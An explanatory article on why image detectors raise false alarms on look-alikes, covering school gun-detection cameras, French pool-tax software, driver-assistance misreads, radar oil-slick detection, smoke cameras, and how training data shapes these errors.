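Omnilert's vice president for marketing, Blake Mitchell, said the company was "truly sorry" for the fear the students and their families experienced. He also pointed out that school staff had cancelled the alert within about two minutes and that everyone who received it was told of the cancellation. That is a reasonable defence of the review, but it doesn't explain why the cancellation was so easy to miss.

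### How many alerts are false?

According to the complaint, more than 99% of Omnilert's alerts in Baltimore County are false positives. This figure draws on the inspector general's report, which measured something slightly different. Matthews gives two findings from that report:

- Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects that the software initially flagged.
- Of the alerts that reached the school district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required staff to notify the police.

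Of every 10,000 objects the software flagged, about 400 reached the district and fewer than four required a call to the police.

The other 396 or more alerts were not necessarily mistakes like the one at Kenwood. Some involved replica weapons or other objects that deserved a closer look. A replica gun is still a look-alike, but a school would probably want to know about it. The 99% figure therefore overestimates the share of alerts that were pointless.

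However, this figure may be too low as a measure of the software alone, because it leaves out the 96% of flagged objects that never reached the district. If nearly all of those were harmless, the software's precision before any review was well below 1%.

Software with low precision may still raise alerts on only a small share of what the cameras record. The inspector general counted 9,500 cameras in the system, and staff received thousands of alerts in about two years. If the total was, for example, 5,000, the average school would have had one about every three and a half weeks. Precision is low partly because guns, like barns in the county example, are rare. In November 2023, a district official told WYPR that staff had found three guns in county schools so far that year (*Baltimore County schools roll out new gun detection system this week*, 2023).

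Staff who cancel almost every alert may start to expect the next one to be false, and the complaint alleges that police already knew the alerts were unreliable. The students' lawyers also warn that people tend to trust an automated alert even when the image contradicts it. Reviewers need enough time and a clear enough image to avoid both errors.

### What schools and vendors say in favour of the cameras

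Omnilert defends its false alarms as an acceptable tradeoff for catching real guns. Mitchell called missing a gun "the worst possible outcome", and the company says human review nearly eliminates false positives. At Kenwood, the reviewers identified the false positive, but armed police still came.

After the incident, the company and the district said the technology had worked as intended. Government Technology reported that the district's superintendent, Myriam Rogers, also defended it at a press conference.

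Cost was a major factor in the district's original decision. The district had tried metal detectors in three schools but found them expensive and difficult to staff, and it worried about students standing in line outside. Contracts cost about $132,000 per entrance, according to the official who spoke to WYPR. At that price, equipping just one entrance at each of the county's 165 schools would have cost about $22 million. The school board instead approved a $2.7 million contract for Omnilert.

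The two systems do different jobs, however. A metal detector can find a gun inside a bag, whereas Omnilert looks for guns that are visible to a camera.

There is some evidence that such systems find real weapons. *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) mentions one district where an AI detection system identified six real firearms. A Baltimore County councilman who reviewed the Kenwood case said officials had shown him examples of Omnilert helping to prevent "bad outcomes", but the district's statement does not describe those examples.

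A count of guns found does not show how many the system missed. In January 2025, a 17-year-old at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, killed another student, Josselin Corea Escalante, and then himself. In a lawsuit from May 2026, a student he injured alleges that Omnilert's system was running but did not identify the handgun before the shooting began. The suit also accuses the company of not adequately disclosing limits related to lighting, distance, camera placement and how much of a weapon is visible. No court has established these allegations.

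The two lawsuits blame the company for opposite errors. A higher threshold might have prevented the alert at Kenwood, but it would also have made the system more likely to miss a gun in poor light or far from the camera.

### A clarinet in Florida

A look-alike can also fool human reviewers. In December 2025, a middle school in Oviedo, Florida, went into lockdown after a camera system from another company, ZeroEyes, flagged a student's clarinet as a gun. According to press reports, the student was wearing a military-style costume for a dress-up day and held the clarinet like a rifle. ZeroEyes employs people to check images before it alerts a school or the police, and they approved this alert.

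The costume and the pose may have misled the reviewers as well as the software. At Kenwood, a second group of reviewers looked at the image and rejected it. In Florida, the school locked down before anyone had worked out that the "rifle" was a clarinet. ZeroEyes defended sending the alert much as Omnilert had, arguing that it was better to respond than to risk ignoring a real gun.

### Undeclared swimming pools in France

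A permanent swimming pool increases the property tax on a French home, so owners have to declare it. The country's tax authority, the Direction générale des Finances publiques (DGFiP), began testing software that finds undeclared pools in aerial photographs. The DGFiP's *L'intelligence artificielle au service de la lutte contre la fraude* (August 2022) describes the process and the first results.

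The software outlines pools and buildings in public photographs from France's national mapping agency. A second program compares the outlines with planning and tax records to find any that appear to be untaxed. An official checks every suspected case before the authority contacts the owner.

The trial covered nine of France's administrative departments, from Brittany to the Mediterranean coast. It led the authority to tax 20,356 more pools, and more than 94% of owners confirmed that their pool was taxable. But the press reported during the trial that the software had an error rate of about 30% and mistook blue tarpaulins, solar panels and tanks for pools.

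The two figures may be compatible, because they can describe different stages of the process. Suppose the software produces 1,000 suspected cases, of which 300 are false. If officials reject 260 of the false ones and keep all the real ones, 740 owners receive a letter and about 95% of them have an undeclared pool. The authority's figure therefore reflects the work of its officials as well as the software. The authority's results omit the number of detections that officials rejected, which is needed to calculate the software's own error rate.

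The 94% also depends on what counts as an error. Some of the other owners may have had a real pool that was not taxable, such as one they could take down after the summer. The software would then have correctly detected a pool, even though the owner owed no tax on it.

Comparing detections with tax records can also make a fairly accurate detector look poor. Suppose it finds 340,000 declared pools and 20,000 undeclared ones, roughly the proportions in the trial, along with 8,000 tarpaulins, solar panels and tanks. Nearly 98% of its detections are pools. The comparison removes the 340,000 declared pools but not the look-alikes, because nobody has declared them as pools. This leaves 28,000 suspected cases, 29% of which are false.

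This example shows why officials could find many look-alikes on their lists even if the software rarely mistook one for a pool, although it doesn't establish that the reported 30% arose this way. Look-alikes would make up a larger share of the list where few owners had failed to declare their pools. In the trial, the newly taxed pools were equivalent to 12.8% of all taxed pools in Ardèche and 2.6% in Alpes-Maritimes. If the software made the same number of mistakes per declared pool in both places, officials in Alpes-Maritimes would have had far more false cases to reject for each real one.

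The authority judged the trial a success and decided to extend the search to the rest of mainland France in the second half of 2022. The newly taxed pools brought in almost €10 million for local governments that year, including €5.7 million for earlier years. The whole project, which also covers undeclared buildings and updates to property maps, had a budget of €24 million for 2021 to 2023.

### Who checks, and who bears the cost of a mistake

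| Case | Who checked the detection | Time available | Result of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenwood High School | Omnilert staff, then school and police safety staff | Two minutes to cancel, 19 until police arrived | Armed police detained students |
| Florida clarinet | ZeroEyes staff | Minutes | The school locked down |
| French swimming pools | A tax official, then the owner | No emergency | An owner may receive an unjustified letter or tax bill |

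Urgency explains part of the difference. If a student really has a gun, waiting a day for a second opinion could be disastrous, whereas tax officials can wait a month to check for an undeclared pool. But at Kenwood, the reviewers reached the right answer 11 minutes before the principal contacted the school's police officer, so speed was not the main problem there.

The French process also lets owners correct a mistake before the authority imposes the tax. An official who examines the same aerial photograph as the software may also mistake a blue tarpaulin for a pool, but the owner knows what is in the garden. At Kenwood, an officer asked Allen whether he had a gun, but according to the complaint, Allen was already in handcuffs.

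A mistake that survives these checks also does much less harm in France. The newly taxed pools brought in an average of about €200 each for 2022, plus about €280 for earlier years. An owner wrongly billed would have a legitimate grievance but could seek a refund. By contrast, Allen's grandfather said that a month after the incident, Allen was in therapy and avoided the benches where the police had found him.

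The mistakes also affect different people. When the pool software mistakes a tarpaulin for a pool, a tax official has to spend time rejecting the detection, so the authority has a reason to seek fewer false ones. A school district also pays for reviewers' time, but a false gun alert does the most harm to students, who have no say in where the company sets its threshold.

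## Which look-alikes mislead detectors on roads, at sea and in fire watch?

A driver-assistance system may have a second or two to classify a red shape as a stop sign or something else, whereas a French tax official can take weeks to check whether a blue shape is a pool or a tarpaulin. Fire services want to know about smoke within minutes. Monitoring the sea for oil is less urgent, but a slick can break up before anyone reaches it. The images also differ, since cars film the road as they move, satellites scan the sea with radar, and many fire cameras film the same hillside all year.

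### Traffic lights on a truck and a yellow moon

Driver-assistance systems look for traffic lights, road signs, vehicles and people. In June 2021, a Tesla driver posted a video in which his car detected one traffic light after another on a highway. The car was detecting real but unlit traffic lights carried by a truck, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 533*.

The detections were correct if the target is any traffic light, but they were all false alarms if the target is a traffic light that controls the road ahead, which is what matters to a driver.

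According to Futurism's *Who put all these traffic lights in the middle of the road?*, the car did not seem to brake hard. But Tesla's *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control* describes a feature that slows the car for every traffic light it detects, including green lights and lights that are off. With that feature on, a similar mistake could slow a car on a fast road.

In July 2021, another driver filmed his Tesla repeatedly mistaking a low moon for a yellow traffic light. He wrote that the car kept trying to slow down, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving Feature Mistakes Moon For Yellow Traffic Light*. Both objects are round, yellow and bright, and appear above the road. A signal lens 30 centimetres across also looks as wide as the moon from about 33 metres away.

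Business Insider described similar cases that year. Owners reported that their cars had mistaken the sun for a red light and had misread Burger King signs. One owner's car always stopped at the same spot in the middle of a road, where a billboard showed a stop sign.

The billboard case is the clearest example of a systematic error, because the car made the same mistake each time it passed. Otherwise, video clips are weak evidence. Owners post the strange moments and not the thousands of billboards their cars ignore, so the clips can't show how often detectors make these errors. They also date from 2021, and Tesla has changed its software many times since.

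Pictures of people pose the same problem as pictures of signs. A life-size pedestrian in a bus advertisement has the outline, clothing and colours of a real one. The picture lacks depth and independent movement, but a detector may not be able to measure either from a single frame.

### Projected pedestrians and hidden signs

In 2020, Nassi and colleagues exploited this weakness in a study of advanced driver-assistance systems (ADAS) called *Phantom of the ADAS*. They projected flat images, such as pedestrians and road signs, onto real surroundings. According to a summary in *Ghost Attack* (2026), the projections could make a car's vision system perceive solid obstacles.

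A projected pedestrian is a decoy, like an inflatable tank, since a person would also recognise the figure. *bAdvertisement* (2022) hid road signs in printed advertisements so that a driver-assistance system would read them but human drivers would not notice them, which is closer to an adversarial example. The danger depends on how much the car does by itself. A system that only warns the driver would give a false warning, but one that controls the car might brake suddenly or swerve.

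*Ghost Attack* argues that higher resolution can make a sensor easier to deceive with a detailed fake, unless it has a proper defence. Nassi and colleagues proposed keeping the existing camera and adding a second check after detection. Small neural networks examine the object's light, surface, depth and surroundings, and the system rejects the object if these do not fit a real one, as when a pedestrian projected onto tarmac has the texture of tarmac.

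### Why calm water looks like oil

At sea, one important target is oil, which ships often discharge on purpose when they clean their tanks. Satellites search for it with synthetic aperture radar, which works at night and through cloud.

The radar sends microwave pulses down at an angle. A perfectly flat sea would reflect them away from the satellite, as a mirror would. Wind normally covers the sea in small ripples, which scatter some of each pulse back. The return is strongest from ripples with a particular spacing, as Yang, Singha and colleagues (2025) explain in *Dataset of oil slicks, look-alikes and remarkable SAR signatures*:

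ripple spacing = radar wavelength ÷ (2 × sine of the radar's angle from the vertical)

Europe's Sentinel-1 satellites use a radar wavelength of about 5.5 centimetres and incidence angles between 29 and 46 degrees, so the ripples that scatter the signal back are roughly 4 to 6 centimetres apart.

Oil dampens these ripples, which makes a slick look dark, but so does any other patch of water without them. The ripples barely form in calm weather, and natural films from plankton and other organisms dampen them much as oil does. Cold water rising from the deep steadies the air above it and brings up nutrients that feed the plankton. Ships leave smooth wakes, and coasts and islands shelter the water from the wind. Rain can flatten the ripples in some conditions and roughen the surface in others.

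Oil slicks are easiest to see in moderate wind, because clean water is as dark as the oil in lighter wind and even an oily surface is rough in stronger wind. Previous studies put the lower limit at 2 to 3 metres per second and the upper limit at 7 to 12.

A sharper photograph would usually distinguish a road from a barn, but a sharper radar image wouldn't reliably separate oil from calm water, because both lack ripples and appear as dark patches. SkyTruth, the non-profit that runs the global slick monitor Cerulean, tells users that this kind of radar data can't definitively identify oil on its own.

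Researchers have worked on distinguishing oil slicks from look-alikes since at least the 1990s. A Canadian team preparing a detector for field tests in 1998 had far fewer examples of slicks than of look-alikes, which affected both how they trained the detector and how they could judge it. In *Oil spill detection by imaging radars* (2017), Alpers, Holt and Zeng still questioned the high success rates that developers often claimed for detectors using the simplest type of radar data.

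### A year of detections in the eastern Mediterranean

Yang and colleagues (2024) designed a more recent system to search Sentinel-1 images of the south-eastern Mediterranean for oil slicks and pass its detections to human operators. They counted detections on look-alikes separately from badly placed boxes on real slicks, so their results show more clearly how often look-alikes misled the system.

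The researchers first trained the detector only on images that contained oil. In images from June 2019, it reported 1,707 objects, although people inspecting the same images had found only 266 slicks. Of the reported objects, 1,182 (69%) were look-alikes. After the researchers added images of look-alikes to the training data, the new detector reported 257 objects, of which 54 (21%) were look-alikes. But the number of slicks missed completely rose from 9 to 55.

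The table gives the second detector's results for the whole of 2019, with the two open-sea areas combined.

| Area | Detections | Share on look-alikes | Slicks missed completely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 5 km of the east coast | 342 | 22.5% | 31.6% |
| 5 to 22 km off the east coast | 98 | 48.0% | 23.4% |
| Within 22 km of the south coast | 559 | 15.4% | 27.6% |
| Open sea | 1,923 | 24.5% | 20.9% |
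| All | 2,922 | 23.3% | 24.0% |

Almost half of the detections 5 to 22 kilometres off the east coast were look-alikes. Wind often leaves large dark areas there, and the people labelling the images marked nearby dark patches as oil only when the evidence was clear, so some of these "look-alikes" may have been real slicks. The total number of detections is also small.

Off the south coast, including the busy waters around Port Said and the Suez Canal, the detector's detections were correct more often than average, but it also missed more slicks than average. Yang and colleagues suggested that thin or ageing slicks resemble ship wakes, which may have made the detector flag fewer slicks.

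No one sampled the water to check the labels, so these figures measure how well the detector agreed with people looking at the same images. If those people also mislabeled a natural film, the detector's mistake was counted as a correct detection.

Newer designs have the same trade-off. *MambaMPD* (2026) describes a model that outlines oil and look-alikes as separate classes. Of the models compared, it scored highest on oil, with an intersection over union of 68.2%, but it scored only 43.6% on look-alikes. In one image, it correctly identified most of a long look-alike but labelled the darkest part as oil. Another model did best on look-alikes but scored only 61.4% on oil.

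*Enhancing Cross Domain SAR Oil Spill Segmentation via Morphological Region Perturbation* (2025) reports that false oil detections off Peru were concentrated near the shore and where the sea state changed sharply.

### What inspectors find on the water

The European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) runs CleanSeaNet, a satellite service that alerts countries to possible oil spills so that they can send a boat or aircraft. EMSA's *CleanSeaNet* (2024) page warns that a detection may be sewage, rubbish, algae or rising cold water instead of oil.

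The European Court of Auditors (2025) examined 7,731 alerts from 2022 and 2023. Countries checked 44% of them and confirmed pollution in only 7% of cases. The European Environment Agency breaks down the 2,464 checks that countries made on site in 2023:

| What the check found | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mineral oil | 133 | 5% |
| Another substance | 399 | 16% |
| An unknown feature | 377 | 15% |
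| A natural phenomenon | 65 | 3% |
| Nothing | 1,490 | 60% |

Between 3% and 78% of the checked alerts were false, depending on what counts as a look-alike. The lower figure counts only the natural phenomena, and the higher one adds the unknown features and the cases where inspectors found nothing. Where they found nothing, the patch of sea may have been calm water when the satellite passed, or it may have held oil that had since dispersed, so the checks do not show that 95% of the alerts were false. Neither figure includes the "other substances", because whether they count as false alerts is a matter of definition, as with the replica guns in Baltimore County. Sewage is not oil, but a coastguard may still want to know about it.

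Delay probably explains part of the gap. The auditors cite a European Commission assessment that the chance of confirming pollution depends on how soon someone checks. Results also vary by country. Denmark checked 70% of its alerts and confirmed pollution in 30%, while Italy checked 88% and confirmed it in 3%.

### Platforms, wind turbines and icebergs

Ships look bright in radar images, unlike oil, which looks dark. A ship's metal hull and fittings have flat sides and corners that send much of each radar pulse straight back. Oil platforms and wind turbines also have flat sides and corners, and icebergs can reflect radar strongly too, so detectors can mistake any of these for ships. When an object covers only a few pixels, the image may not have enough detail to distinguish a small ship from an iceberg of the same length.

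Many ships broadcast their identity and position by radio, so an operator can match a bright point to a known vessel. A point without a match may be an iceberg, but it may also be a ship that isn't broadcasting. SkyTruth warns that a polluter may be one of these "dark" vessels. Authorities looking for illegal fishing or dumping may be especially interested in such ships, so they can't discard every unmatched point.

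### Fog, cloud and a bedroom lamp

Fire-watch cameras look for smoke because it often rises above trees or a ridge before flames are visible. Smoke is pale, soft-edged and partly transparent, with no fixed shape. Fog, low cloud, haze and dust from a dirt road can share all these features.

*Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) tests two small detectors on a collection of fire and smoke images. Their false alarms included a forest in fog, clouds over mountains and a warm lamp on a bedroom wall. Both detectors also marked small spots near the horizon in images from fixed hillside cameras. Some of these may have been distant smoke that nobody had labelled. Conversely, a white plume from a power station's cooling towers was labelled as smoke.

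The researchers set the thresholds so that the detectors would raise an alarm on 95% of images with fire or smoke. Both detectors raised alarms on more than 99% of images with fire and smoke together, but on only about 92% and 91% of images with smoke alone. The average doesn't show this weakness, which matters most for early warning because faint smoke is often the first sign of a wildfire. Stricter targets brought many more false alarms, because no reasonable threshold would catch some of the missed images.

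*AI4Fire* (2026), which has the most recent figures on false-alarm rates, tested six general-purpose AI models, including GPT-6 Astra, on 224 camera frames from 17 fires in 2026. Half of the frames contained smoke. Given one frame at a time, the models found 51% to 64% of the smoke and raised false alarms on at most 2.4% of the clear frames.

Even at 2.4%, a camera that takes a picture every minute would raise about 35 false alarms a day, since almost all of its 1,440 daily frames contain no smoke. The false alarms would probably come in runs, because a bank of fog can stay in view for hours. The true rate could be higher or lower, because it depends on the local weather and the test included only a few false alarms.

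### Movement over time

Comparing an earlier view with a later one can help if the target and the look-alike change differently. If a car 33 metres from a traffic light halves that distance, the light appears twice as wide, while the moon stays the same size. Lights on a truck also stay about the same size if the car follows at a steady distance. But a stop sign on a billboard appears to grow just as a real one does, so comparing sizes would not have solved that case.

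Satellite images taken many hours apart can still be enough to track a slick. On 16 December 2022, the Mediterranean detector missed a possible slick among look-alikes. An image from the next day showed a similarly shaped slick, and a simulation of wind and currents suggested it had drifted from the earlier position. Repeat images also help distinguish ships from platforms and turbines, which stay in place, but not from icebergs, which drift.

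In fire watch, movement is less useful for telling smoke from look-alikes because fog and clouds move too. SmokeyNet, a system for cameras in southern California, compares two consecutive frames, but its developers still reported many false alarms from clouds and haze, according to *Fighting Fires from Space* (2025). *AI4Fire* also gave its models an earlier frame from the same camera. The models then found between 55% and 74% of the smoke, but the false-alarm rate rose to between 2.4% and 6% in four of the six. The other two had no false alarms in either test. An earlier frame makes any change easier to see, including the arrival of a cloud.

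### A second sensor

Another sensor helps most if it measures something the look-alike lacks. A laser scanner measures distance, so it should detect only a flat road where a projector shows a pedestrian. But laser scanners can make mistakes too. In *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), a self-driving test car braked hard because reflections made its laser scanner detect a vehicle that was not there.

A laser scanner would also detect something solid where the billboard stands, so the car would still need to work out that the sign on it was a picture.

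For oil, the extra information often comes from weather data. A dark patch is more likely to be calm water if the wind was very light, and satellite measurements of chlorophyll can point to algae. In SkyTruth's *Verified Slicks* (2025), human reviewers use wind, nearby ships and the patch's shape to reject look-alikes. Their review takes up to two weeks, so the results are more useful to journalists than to clean-up crews. According to the European Space Agency (ESA), the Mediterranean system's developers also had a person confirm each detection before they warned the authorities.

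Better radar may also help. Quigley, Johansson and Jones (2026), in *Distinguishing Mineral Oil Slicks From Low-Wind Areas Using High-SNR Synthetic Aperture Radar*, propose a way to tell oil from calm water in a single image. The method needs radar with a strong signal relative to its noise, because both surfaces return so little of the pulse.

A heat-sensing camera could tell a fire from fog if the fire were in view. If a ridge hides the flames, the camera may pick up only the smoke, which cools as it spreads.

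### A map of fixed objects

Maps are most useful on roads, where traffic lights and signs have known positions. A car with a map of every signal could ignore the moon, the truck and the billboard. Tesla's feature already uses GPS data along with its cameras, and the company says the feature works best on roads where Teslas often drive. But a car that relied only on the map would also miss temporary lights at roadworks.

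At sea, a map of platforms and wind turbines can remove many false ship detections. It can also help detect oil, because a dark patch near a likely source is more suspicious. *Improving the accuracy of SAR-based oil slick detection* (Raphael, Schatz and Avery, 2023) describes SkyTruth's tests of filters based on distance to shipping lanes and offshore structures.

Fire services could map cooling towers and factory chimneys so that their plumes don't raise an alarm every day. Fog could still cause false alarms, and detectors could miss a real fire behind a chimney.

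Some oil look-alikes are predictable enough to map. C-CORE, a Canadian research organisation, found that they often recur in the same place at the same time of year. For example, cold air flowing down from the mountains of Lebanon leaves similar patterns off the same valleys. But real spills can recur too. The Mediterranean images included a coastal site with regular spills from land, which a filter that ignored every recurring dark patch would have missed.

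## How does training data create these confusions?

A map or a second sensor can remove a look-alike only after the detector has mistaken it for a target. Detectors often make this mistake because of their training data, and sometimes because of what the data left out.

### A barn, a field and a road

Suppose a simple barn detector records whether an object is long, pale and closed at both ends, with 1 for yes and 0 for no for each. A barn is (1, 1, 1). The only negative examples in the training data are fields, which are (0, 0, 0).

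Many rules would separate these examples, including "accept anything long". A standard choice is the maximum-margin rule, which places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest example on each side. Here the boundary crosses the line from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1) at its midpoint and at a right angle, so all three features get the same weight:

accept if long + pale + closed > 1.5

A road is long and pale but continues past the edge of the image, so its features are (1, 1, 0). It scores 2, and the detector reports a barn. Every label was correct, and the rule makes no mistakes on the training examples. But barns and fields differ in all three features, so the examples can't show which difference matters.

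Adding the road to the training data as a labelled negative moves all the weight to whether the ends are closed, because that is the only feature that distinguishes the road from the barn. The rule becomes "accept if closed > 0.5".

The second rule wrongly accepts a pond, which the first rule rejects. A pond is closed all the way round but neither long nor pale, so it is (0, 0, 1). If the pond is also labelled as a negative, the maximum-margin rule becomes long + pale + 2 × closed > 3, which rejects the field, the road and the pond.

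| Object | Trained on barn and field (accept above 1.5) | Road added (accept above 0.5) | Road and pond added (accept above 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barn | 3, accepted | 1, accepted | 4, accepted |
| Field | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Road | 2, accepted | 0 | 2 |
| Pond | 1 | 1, accepted | 2 |

A real detector learns thousands of features from pixels and minimises its average error over many examples, whereas this rule has to classify every example correctly. One road example would therefore change a real detector much less than it changes this rule.

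### A list with no "none of these"

A classifier trained only on barns, houses and sheds has to divide its confidence among those three classes, usually with a softmax function, which converts each class's raw score into a share of the total. If a road gets raw scores of 3 for barn and 0 for the others, the barn's share is e³ ÷ (e³ + 1 + 1), or 91%. A real barn with raw scores of 6 for barn and 0 for the others would get 99.5%. The road has half the barn's raw score but almost the same confidence, because softmax measures only how much better "barn" fits than "house" or "shed".

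*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) described deep networks as designed for a fixed list of classes. Rejecting images with low softmax scores helped somewhat but did not solve the problem. *Cascading Unknown Detection with Known Classification for Open Set Recognition* (2024) still described networks as confidently assigning unknown classes to known ones.

Detectors can also label an object as background, but they learn what background looks like from the same training images, so they may still mistake a road for a barn.

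In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) tested the effect of training on more classes. They chose 10 classes of small images as known and 10 others as unknown, then trained one network on only the 10 known classes and another on those plus 80 more. For both networks, they used only the highest raw score among the 10 known classes to separate known images from unknown ones.

With the short list of classes, a randomly chosen known image outscored a randomly chosen unknown one about 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With the long list, the figure was 89%. This is experimental evidence that training on few classes causes some of the confusion. But the network with the long list was also trained on far more images, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the longer list from the effect of more varied data.

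### Look-alikes missing from the background

Several earlier cases resemble the road example. For instance, the network that mistook a bridge for mussel rafts had no bridges in its training data. But nobody retrained it with bridges to see whether the error disappeared, so we can only infer that their absence caused it.

The Mediterranean oil detector is a good test case because its developers added images of look-alikes to its training data. Detections on look-alikes fell by 95% and all other detections by 61%, so the detector became less likely to flag anything, but especially look-alikes.

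Training on more background of the same kind may not help. In the poultry-barn study, detectors trained on more empty land did not produce fewer false alarms. That land included roads, yet the detector still marked roads in South Dakota as barns. The roads in the training area may have looked different, or there may have been too few of them to affect the average error. The study did not test either explanation.

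### High scores far from the training data

A network can also be very confident about an input unlike anything in its training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved this for a common type of network, built from units called ReLUs that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. As a result, the network divides all possible inputs into regions and applies a simple linear formula within each one.

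As an input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, it eventually stays in one of the outermost regions, which extend forever. There, the gap between the highest class score and the others keeps growing. Under a mild condition, the network's confidence in one class approaches 100% for almost any starting input.

The first barn rule behaves the same way. Suppose a standard logistic function converts the amount by which an object's score exceeds 1.5 into a confidence. A barn gets 82%. A road twice as long and twice as pale as any barn in the training data, at (2, 2, 0), gets 92% even though its ends are open. A road five times as long and five times as pale as any of those barns gets 99.98%.

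Pixels have a maximum brightness, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. Hein and colleagues therefore tested it on images of random noise, multiplying the pixel values until a network was 99.9% confident and then cutting them back to the permitted range. On all four datasets, normally trained networks were still over 95% confident on more than 98% of the resulting images, though ordinary cameras rarely produce such images.

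Another of their experiments is more informative about look-alikes. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and tested it on other kinds of images. They then repeated the training with noise images added, training the network to give all ten digits equal confidence on those images. The "accepted" columns use a threshold that accepts 95% of real digits.

| Test images | Average confidence, normal training | Average confidence, noise added | Accepted, normal training | Accepted, noise added |
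|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten letters | 82% | 79% | 37% | 36% |
| Clothing | 65% | 37% | 12% | 3% |
| Greyscale photographs | 49% | 11% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Noise | 46% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The images most like digits caused the most false acceptances, and training with noise as negative examples barely changed that. Negative examples that look nothing like the target can therefore teach a network to reject strange inputs but not look-alikes.

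Similarity does not always predict confidence this well. Hein and colleagues trained a network on ten classes of colour photographs, and its confidence was higher on noise (83%) than on photographs of other kinds of objects (76%).

### Textures and small parts

Training data can also lead a network to use features that look-alikes share with the target. Many developers train a network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, before adapting it to a particular task. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested which features such networks use. Convolutional neural networks (CNNs) were then the standard networks for images.

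The researchers showed people and networks 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the surface, people chose the shape 96% of the time, compared with 22% for ResNet-50, a widely used network.

They then repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that an object's surface no longer indicated its class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images chose the shape 81% of the time. The network's design was the same, so the training data must have caused the change.

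*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) showed that a network can classify most images using only small patches. The network scored each patch of 33 by 33 pixels separately and averaged the scores, ignoring where the patches were. The correct class was among its five highest-scoring classes for 87.6% of images. For such a network, a picture of five loose wheels contains more evidence of a bicycle than a normal photograph of a bicycle does.

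This design made it easy to see which patches led to mistakes. Typewriter keys counted as evidence for a handheld computer, and writing on a T-shirt as evidence for a book jacket. The network often recognised the tench, a large fish, by human fingers against a green background, because anglers tend to hold the fish up for a photograph.

A barn and a road can also look alike in small patches. Each pixel in the poultry photographs covers about a metre, so a 33-pixel patch covers about 33 metres. On a barn 150 metres long, a patch centred anywhere along the middle 117 metres would show a pale strip with two parallel edges, but neither end of the barn. The poultry detector could combine information from a larger area, so this is only a possible explanation for its errors on roads.

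*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) revised the earlier claim about texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues pointed out that in the mixed images, the second object's texture also covered the background and often contained pieces of that object's shape. Instead of using such images, they removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy a network kept.

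An older ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy on images with the texture smoothed away. It kept 83% on images cut into nine shuffled tiles, which destroys the overall shape, but only 28% with 36 smaller tiles, which also breaks up local shapes such as an ear or a wheel. A ResNet-50 trained with newer methods kept 62% on the 36-tile images, so here too the training made much of the difference.

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) supports the criticism about backgrounds. When the researchers removed the conflicting texture around the object, shape scores rose substantially across 86 networks. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, add that the original score is a ratio, so a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%.

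The idea that networks can classify an image from small parts has held up better than the idea that they rely on texture in particular. The distinction may not matter much for a road and a barn, since they share both pale surfaces and straight edges. Burgert and colleagues also found that networks trained on aerial and satellite images relied more on texture than those trained on everyday photographs, so the texture claim may fit aerial mapping better than ImageNet. However, all these studies tested image classifiers, and none counted a detector's false alarms on look-alikes.

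### Railway tracks labelled as buildings

A detector may also learn a confusion directly from wrong labels. Shahzad, Maurer and colleagues (2018), in *Buildings Detection in VHR SAR Images Using Fully Convolution Neural Networks*, used OpenStreetMap to label buildings in a radar image of Berlin. The map showed some railway tracks at the central station as a building, so the training data did too.

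But the trained network still distinguished tracks from buildings, which Shahzad and colleagues attributed to the small share of tracks with the wrong label. That is plausible, because this kind of training tends to push an object's score towards the share of similar examples that people labelled as the target. If a quarter of similar-looking track pixels have the label "building", their score should settle near 0.25, below a threshold of 0.5. If 60% do, their score should exceed the threshold and the network should mistake the tracks for buildings.

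No one varied the share of wrong labels in Berlin to test this, but the researchers trained two networks on the same area. One used labels based on OpenStreetmap, and the other used labels based on aerial photographs, which did not have the error at the station. When checked against hand-drawn labels, the first network classified 82.8% of pixels correctly and the second 83.0%.

Wrong labels had a clearer effect on testing. Another version of the network matched the map-based test labels on 83.5% of pixels, and on 92.1% after the researchers corrected those labels by hand. Some of the network's apparent errors were therefore errors in the map, mainly missing buildings and misidentified structures such as the tracks.

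### The familiarity hypothesis

Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis is that unknown objects sometimes get lower scores than known ones because a network responds mostly to the absence of features it has learned, and much less to the presence of new ones.

If the barn detector had a fourth feature, "has lane markings", its value would be 0 in every training example, because neither barns nor fields have them. The first rule would therefore give the feature no weight. To a person, lane markings are strong evidence that something isn't a barn, but they couldn't lower this detector's score. The road would still lose points only for its open ends. The markings would count against the road only if the labelled negatives included a road with markings.

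If the hypothesis is right, look-alikes should be the hardest unknown objects to reject, because they have most of the familiar features. A field lacks three of the barn's features, a pond lacks two and a road lacks only one.

To test the hypothesis, Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on eight kinds of objects, including boats and dogs, and blurred the objects in photographs to find which of the network's features responded to them. They then showed it 857 images of seven other kinds, including cats and buses. Almost all the variation in how familiar these images appeared came from features that normally respond to a known object and raise its score. For the images that appeared most familiar, those features contributed even more to the score than they did for a typical known object.

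If the hypothesis is right, hiding part of a known object should also make it seem new. When the researchers blurred the known objects, the network's ability to tell them from unknown ones fell from 67% to 54% on the same measure as before, which is close to chance. They also tried a method that checks whether an image's whole pattern of features is unusual. This method should work well if networks represent novelty itself, but it did far worse than the raw class score, scoring 60% against 88% on one dataset.

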